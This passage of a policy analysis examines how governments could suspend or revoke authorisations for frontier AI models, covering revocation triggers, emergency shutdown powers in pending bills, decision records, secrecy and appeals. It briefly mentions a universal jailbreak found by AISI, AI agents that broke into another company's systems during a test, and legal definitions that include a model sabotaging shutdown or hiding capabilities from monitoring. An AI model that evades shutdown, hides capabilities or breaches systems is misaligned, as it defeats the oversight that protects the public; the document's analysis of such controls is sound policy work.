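Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections immediately once it had confirmed that a jailbreak belonged to the most severe class. Its example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. A company should respond immediately in that case, but the government's trigger for suspending an authorisation has to apply before attacks reach that stage. The companies drafting the severity scale also sell or host AI models, so someone independent should confirm any score that could lead to a suspension or prevent one.

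### Triggers set in advance

A revocation trigger is an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that suspends, narrows or ends an authorisation. Publishing the triggers makes it harder for officials to invent a reason to punish one company, and it also makes it harder for them to ignore a warning because acting would be expensive. The deadlines below are illustrative:

| Trigger | Response | Deadline |
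|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak within reach of the attackers in the threat description | The developer blocks it or moves the affected function to an older model | 24 hours if the method is public, otherwise 72 |
| Theft of the weights | The developer tells the regulator, which warns likely targets and freezes approvals of the developer's stronger models | Report within 24 hours; freeze until the developer repairs its security |
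| Confirmed serious misuse | The developer closes the accounts and keeps the records; the regulator suspends the function if others could repeat the misuse | Close accounts at once; report within 24 hours |
| Monitoring failure | The developer limits the riskiest functions to vetted users and searches its stored logs for missed attacks | Limit access within 24 hours of discovery |
| Withheld evidence | The regulator blocks any expansion of access, and revokes the authorisation if the developer deliberately hid something that could have changed the finding | Seven days to supply the evidence |
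| New dangerous capability | The developer restricts it while the regulator tests the safeguards again | Restrict within 72 hours; retest within 30 days |

The first trigger refers to the threat description because a government laboratory with months of work and full access might defeat any model. AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have met this trigger if the specified attackers had similar skills and enough time. OpenAI could then have avoided suspension by fixing the flaw before the deadline and letting AISI verify the fix.

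If a model's weights are stolen, switching off the hosted version would not stop the thief from running a copy, and it would take a useful tool away from defenders. But the theft shows that the developer can't protect its weights, which is a strong reason not to let it deploy more dangerous models.

A single case of misuse does not prove that a finding was wrong, because officials do not expect safeguards to stop every attacker. The regulator can set a trigger for action by calculating how many cases would be surprising if the finding were right. Suppose officials expected an average of two serious cases a year, or 0.5 per quarter, and that cases occur independently. The chance of two or more in a quarter is then about 9%, so a trigger of two would cause a false alarm roughly every three years. The chance of three or more is about 1.4%. Two cases in a quarter could therefore prompt a review,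 and three a suspension.

Withholding evidence is serious even if the safeguards turn out to be sound, because officials can no longer trust the developer's other evidence. FirstEnergy's false statements about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant are an example. An honest mistake deserves a milder response, because developers who expect to lose their authorisation for admitting an error will be tempted to hide it. Anthropic found and disclosed its own eleven-month classifier gap, and a regulator should want other companies to find and disclose theirs.

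New capabilities can appear after release, when users give a model better tools or find better ways to direct it. The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI to act earlier. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to set and stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. A developer that exceeded its limit would have to deal with the problem before releasing the model.

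### Emergency powers in the bills

In June the Commerce Department had to rely on export controls, which were not written for AI safeguards. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited this in arguing for their AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) calls the use of an export law awkward and says the government needs clear authority and a process for shutting down rogue models. The bill would require large developers to maintain the ability to cut off individual users, suspend access or shut a model down.

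The table compares the emergency powers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with those in the July text of the FRONTIER Act:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue an order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| What they must conclude | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" has occurred |
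| Time limit on the order | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None |
| When developers must report incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Maximum civil penalty for violating an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Lieu's office says the Kill Switch Act addresses both the Fable 5 case and the attack on Hugging Face, but its text might cover neither. Covered incidents must happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing. They include a model sabotaging a shutdown, concealing a capability from monitoring, pursuing an unintended goal, or engaging in unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. Amazon's report described a bypass that its researchers found, with no known victims.

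The Hugging Face attack began during a structured test. The government could argue that it was no longer a structured test once the agents broke into another company's systems, but OpenAI could dispute that. The main model was also an internal prototype, while the bill is aimed at companies that make their technology available to others. Congress could fix these problems by covering unreleased models and any effects outside a test environment, and by letting officials act on a credible risk before an incident occurs.

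The FRONTIER Act would let officials act earlier and give developers more protection. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The order could be limited to certain users or functions. It would have to state what would end it, which Lutnick's June letter did not do. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

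However, the bill defines its central term loosely. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A secretary could argue that any model with strong hacking skills already presents such a risk. Before making the full finding, the secretary must apply to the case any methods the department has published. The emergency section doesn't require the department to publish any, so a secretary who wanted more discretion could publish none.

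The bill would also bar the government, including the president, from using other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That is a valuable protection against a repeat of June, but officials might avoid it by citing a different ground. Lutnick's directive relied partly on the risk that exports would reach foreign military-intelligence services, and a future secretary could cite the same risk.

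A jailbreak alone would not count as a "critical safety incident" under the FRONTIER Act, though theft of the weights would. A developer could therefore discover a universal jailbreak and not have to report it within 72 hours unless it led to harm or another listed incident. An independent verification organisation would have to refer a model to the secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that a failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But it can only act on jailbreaks it knows about, so the bill should require developers to report serious ones directly.

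The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. An early emergency power is reasonable because models improve quickly. But for those 18 months, officials could halt models without the standards the act is meant to create, much as they did in June. Congress could reduce that danger by writing a few temporary triggers for halting orders into the act and making early orders expire after 14 days.

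None of these powers will help if a shutdown fails or does more damage than the threat. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. On 12 June Anthropic took about four and a half hours after receiving the directive to cut off every user, which would be too slow if thousands of agents were attacking a bank. A regulator could require quarterly drills in which the developer moves a random group of customers to the older model at an agreed time. The drills would measure how long the switch takes and show which hospitals or power companies can't manage without the newer model.

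## The written record, secrecy and appeal

Requiring officials to write down their reasons before deciding at least ensures that they have reasons. Howard Lutnick did not properly explain his restriction of Fable 5 in June 2026 or his later approval of it. As a result, Anthropic had little to rebut when he restricted the model, and other developers could learn little from its approval.

### What a decision document contains

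A good decision document lets a stranger follow the official's reasoning from the legal standard to the conclusion and see where it might be wrong. The table sketches one for Fable 5's return on 30 June, and everything in it except the test results is invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable assurance that the safeguards will stop the specified attackers from gaining material uplift towards mass harm |
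| Scope | Fable 5 with the new classifier, for the general public |
| Evidence relied on | All 2,000 submissions to a private jailbreak contest failed; the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| Contrary evidence | AISI's testers sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task |
| Why it did not prevail | They could not reliably complete a long task, and monitoring should catch an attacker who keeps trying for days |
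| Remaining uncertainty | The classifier is less than three weeks old, so nobody has attacked it for long |
| Conditions | Monthly surprise red-team tests; the authorisation lapses after six months |
| Dissent | One reviewer would have admitted only verified users until AISI had tested the model again |

The official's answer to the contrary evidence deserves the closest reading. A critic could ask how anyone knows that monitoring catches persistent attackers. If the official can't cite test results, the finding is unsupported. The dissent also gives officials an obvious place to look if something later goes wrong.

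### How drug and reactor regulators publish their reasons

Within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must publish its "action package". The package includes the agency scientists' reviews, a summary of their disagreements and how the agency resolved them, and the names of the staff who took part and agreed to be named. Managers may overrule a scientist's finished review but may not alter it.

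In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, based largely on a study of 12 boys. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, overruled reviewers who thought the company had not shown that the drug was likely to help. Ellis Unger, a senior official who sided with the reviewers, appealed to the commissioner, who deferred to Woodcock. The FDA published the dispute, so outsiders could see which evidence the two sides interpreted differently and who had made the decision.

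The FDA has been much less open about rejections. It began releasing batches of its rejection letters only in 2025. In 2015, Peter Lurie and other FDA staff compared 61 of these letters with what the companies told the public. The companies' press releases covered only 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. An AI regulator should publish its refusals too, or the public will have to rely on the developer's account of them.

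At the NRC, staff explain in a safety evaluation report why each part of a reactor's design meets the rules. The agency publishes the report without trade secrets or security details. Opponents can challenge an application at a hearing if they have a personal stake and a specific, supported objection. A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, hears the evidence and writes a decision. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a court. The commissioners publish their own disagreements. When they approved the Vogtle licence in 2012, the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against it, saying he could not support the licence "as if Fukushima had never happened".

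A hearing lets outsiders test the reasoning before the decision, whereas the FDA publishes its package afterwards. But hearings can be slow. The owner of the Oyster Creek plant applied to renew its licence in 2005 and waited almost four years, partly because of a contested hearing. An AI regulator could hold hearings, perhaps once a year, on the general standard and the public part of the threat description. It could then decide on individual models without a hearing and publish an FDA-style package for each.

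### How courts review technical findings

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a court must set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect it to its decision. The government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The Court ruled against the government because officials had not properly considered requiring airbags alone. An official who approved a model by citing a jailbreak contest, and ignored that a government team had broken the same safeguards, would probably lose in court.

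Courts also generally judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed "contrived".

Judges don't redo the science. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), environmental groups challenged an NRC rule that required licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of long-lived nuclear waste would have no significant environmental impact, although no permanent repository existed. The Supreme Court upheld the rule without dissent. It said that when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential".

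An AI regulator would surely cite that case to defend a judgement about jailbreaks. But the NRC won partly because it had considered the uncertainty and disclosed it. It had also explained that cautious assumptions elsewhere in its analysis helped offset an optimistic one. An official who hid the weak points in a safety case would have much less claim to the same deference.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer to agencies' factual findings, and Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term.

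In an AI case, a judge would therefore decide whether help from a rival's model counts as "publicly available" under the FRONTIER Act. The judge would still defer to the official's judgement that a red team's results show material uplift. "Adequate" is harder to classify because it mixes a legal question with a technical one, so Congress should say explicitly that the regulator may define it.

### The export-control exemption

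Most of these rules did not protect Anthropic in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) exempts decisions made under it from judicial review under the APA and from most of the APA's procedural requirements. Congress had a sensible reason for this. If the government learns that a shipment of chips is going to a foreign army, it can't wait for public comments before stopping the shipment, and explaining the decision in court might expose a spy.

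The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka describes the result for Fable 5 as "No litigation window. No administrative process." The government normally keeps "is informed" letters private, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but has typically used them to restrict sales to particular buyers, not to every foreign national. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who considered the legal basis plausible, still called the Fable 5 directive a "standardless export letter" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

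Because of the exemption, a court could not use the *State Farm* test to ask whether Lutnick had considered that weaker models could produce the same output. A challenger could still argue that he had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded his powers. The second argument rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a company on a Commerce Department trade blacklist lost its appeal for a temporary block on the listing because it could not identify a clear and specific prohibition that the department had broken.

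ECRA plainly bars the department from charging a fee for considering an export licence, and an article in Lawfare argues that the government broke this rule by demanding a share of the revenue from computer chip sales to China. The act has no equally plain rule that remote use of a model is not an export.

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the directive, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate it, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Its best argument may be the one in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. According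 to the essay, this reply is weak because the same rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which let the government argue that the court had nothing left to decide. The restriction lasted 18 days, and even a good legal argument may come too late to help against one that short.

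### Should the criteria be secret?

The August framework for reviewing models raises the same problem before release. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the benchmark and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework is not. A White House official said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

There are good reasons to keep part of the written record secret. A developer with the benchmark questions could train its model to fail them and avoid review. If the government disclosed that it assumes an attacker with 50 false accounts, a criminal would know to open 60. A list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA might reveal which American systems are vulnerable. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that some of the secrecy around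 the benchmark may be unavoidable.

These are reasons to hide test questions and weaknesses, but much weaker reasons to hide who decides, what a developer must submit, or what counts as a pass.

Critics worry most that officials could misuse criteria nobody else can see. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor his family had invested in, or that officials could demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. Conner presents these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened, but under the current system outsiders might never find out if one did.

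Anthropic's other dispute with the government helps explain the worry. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over a contract. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as reported in Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A divided appeals court in Washington later ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

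Neither ruling concerned Fable 5 or shows that Lutnick acted out of spite. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive, and the government gave no detailed reasons that might have reassured people. If Lutnick's reasons were good, a written finding would have protected him too.

Dean Ball, who worked on the administration's AI Action Plan, made a more basic complaint in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Ball later announced that he was joining OpenAI, which has an interest in what the standard is, but Lutnick's silence about it fits Ball's account. Ball wrote in June, before the framework existed, and publishing the framework would be the easiest way to show that his complaint no longer holds.

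Secrecy also favours large developers. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 groups as different as Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, warns that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Even if the government told nobody the threshold, developers that submit more models could learn more about it. Suppose the threshold is one of 128 possible scores, and a developer can estimate its own models' scores. Each time the government says whether a model is covered, the developer learns whether the threshold is above or below that model's score. The developer could find the threshold by submitting seven well-chosen versions of a model, since 2^7 = 128. A start-up that submits one model a year would learn far less.

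Some of the harm falls on customers as well. Five senators argue in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that companies will switch to Chinese models if they can't predict when American ones might become unavailable. They note that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. This is thin evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but a hospital choosing a model would reasonably want one that will still be available next month.

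### Four ways to protect real secrets

The senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex, and a finding could take the same form. The NRC splits its design basis threat similarly. An AI regulator could publish its standard, its procedure and the assumed attacker's general skills. The benchmark questions, exact account numbers and unpatched weaknesses would go in the annex.

Officials might be tempted to put anything embarrassing in the annex, so the law should require the public part to state every reason necessary to the decision, at least in general terms. In June, officials could have said that they suspected foreign access to Mythos 5 without saying what their suspicion was based on. Anthropic would then have known to answer questions about its list of partners as well as Fable's classifiers.

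Outsiders with security clearances could check the annex. The NRC lets people involved in a hearing see protected security information if they need it for their case and pass a background check. Outside review works only if officials can't handpick friendly reviewers. Congress could have a body such as the National Academies choose a standing panel in advance. The panel could then state publicly whether the secret evidence supports the public reasons. Readers would still have to trust the panel, but that is easier than trusting the official who made the decision.

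The developer needs more than the panel's assurance, because it may know that the evidence is wrong. *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) offers a useful minimum for what the developer should receive. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site, under a law that barred courts from reviewing his decision. The appeals court in Washington still held that the company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond. Anthropic, by contrast, said in June that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

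A summary with reasons doesn't have to help attackers. Within three weeks of the directive, Anthropic described what Amazon's researchers got from Fable and how often the new classifier blocked their technique. The government could have published a similar summary without revealing the prompts.

Much of what is still withheld can be published after a delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI regulator could publish its reasons within a week of a decision and the jailbreak technique 90 days after the developer blocks it. Before publishing the technique, the regulator should check whether it still works on other models. If it works on one with published weights, which nobody can patch, the technique should stay in the annex longer.

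### An appeal that finishes in time

A developer should be able to appeal before its model becomes obsolete. The Commerce Department's rules let companies appeal some export decisions to an under secretary, but this decision came from Lutnick, the under secretary's boss. A board like the NRC's, with one lawyer and two technical experts who took no part in the original decision, would be more credible. It could read the annex, hear both sides and rule within 14 days. The suspension would stay in force in the meantime but would lapse if the board missed its deadline. Either side could then go to an appeals court, which would apply the ordinary APA test to the written record.

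The government can fairly object that lawsuits would make officials timid. Officials would hesitate to refuse approval but not to grant it, because developers will sue only over refusals. Outsiders usually can't challenge an approval in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone could not challenge the FDA's decisions to make it easier to obtain, because those decisions had not injured them. The NRC generally presumes that people living within 50 miles of a reactor have enough at stake to seek a hearing, but a pandemic could spread anywhere, so a similar boundary would not work. Congress could instead appoint a public advocate with a security clearance, who could challenge an approval before the same board and would face the same 14-day deadline.
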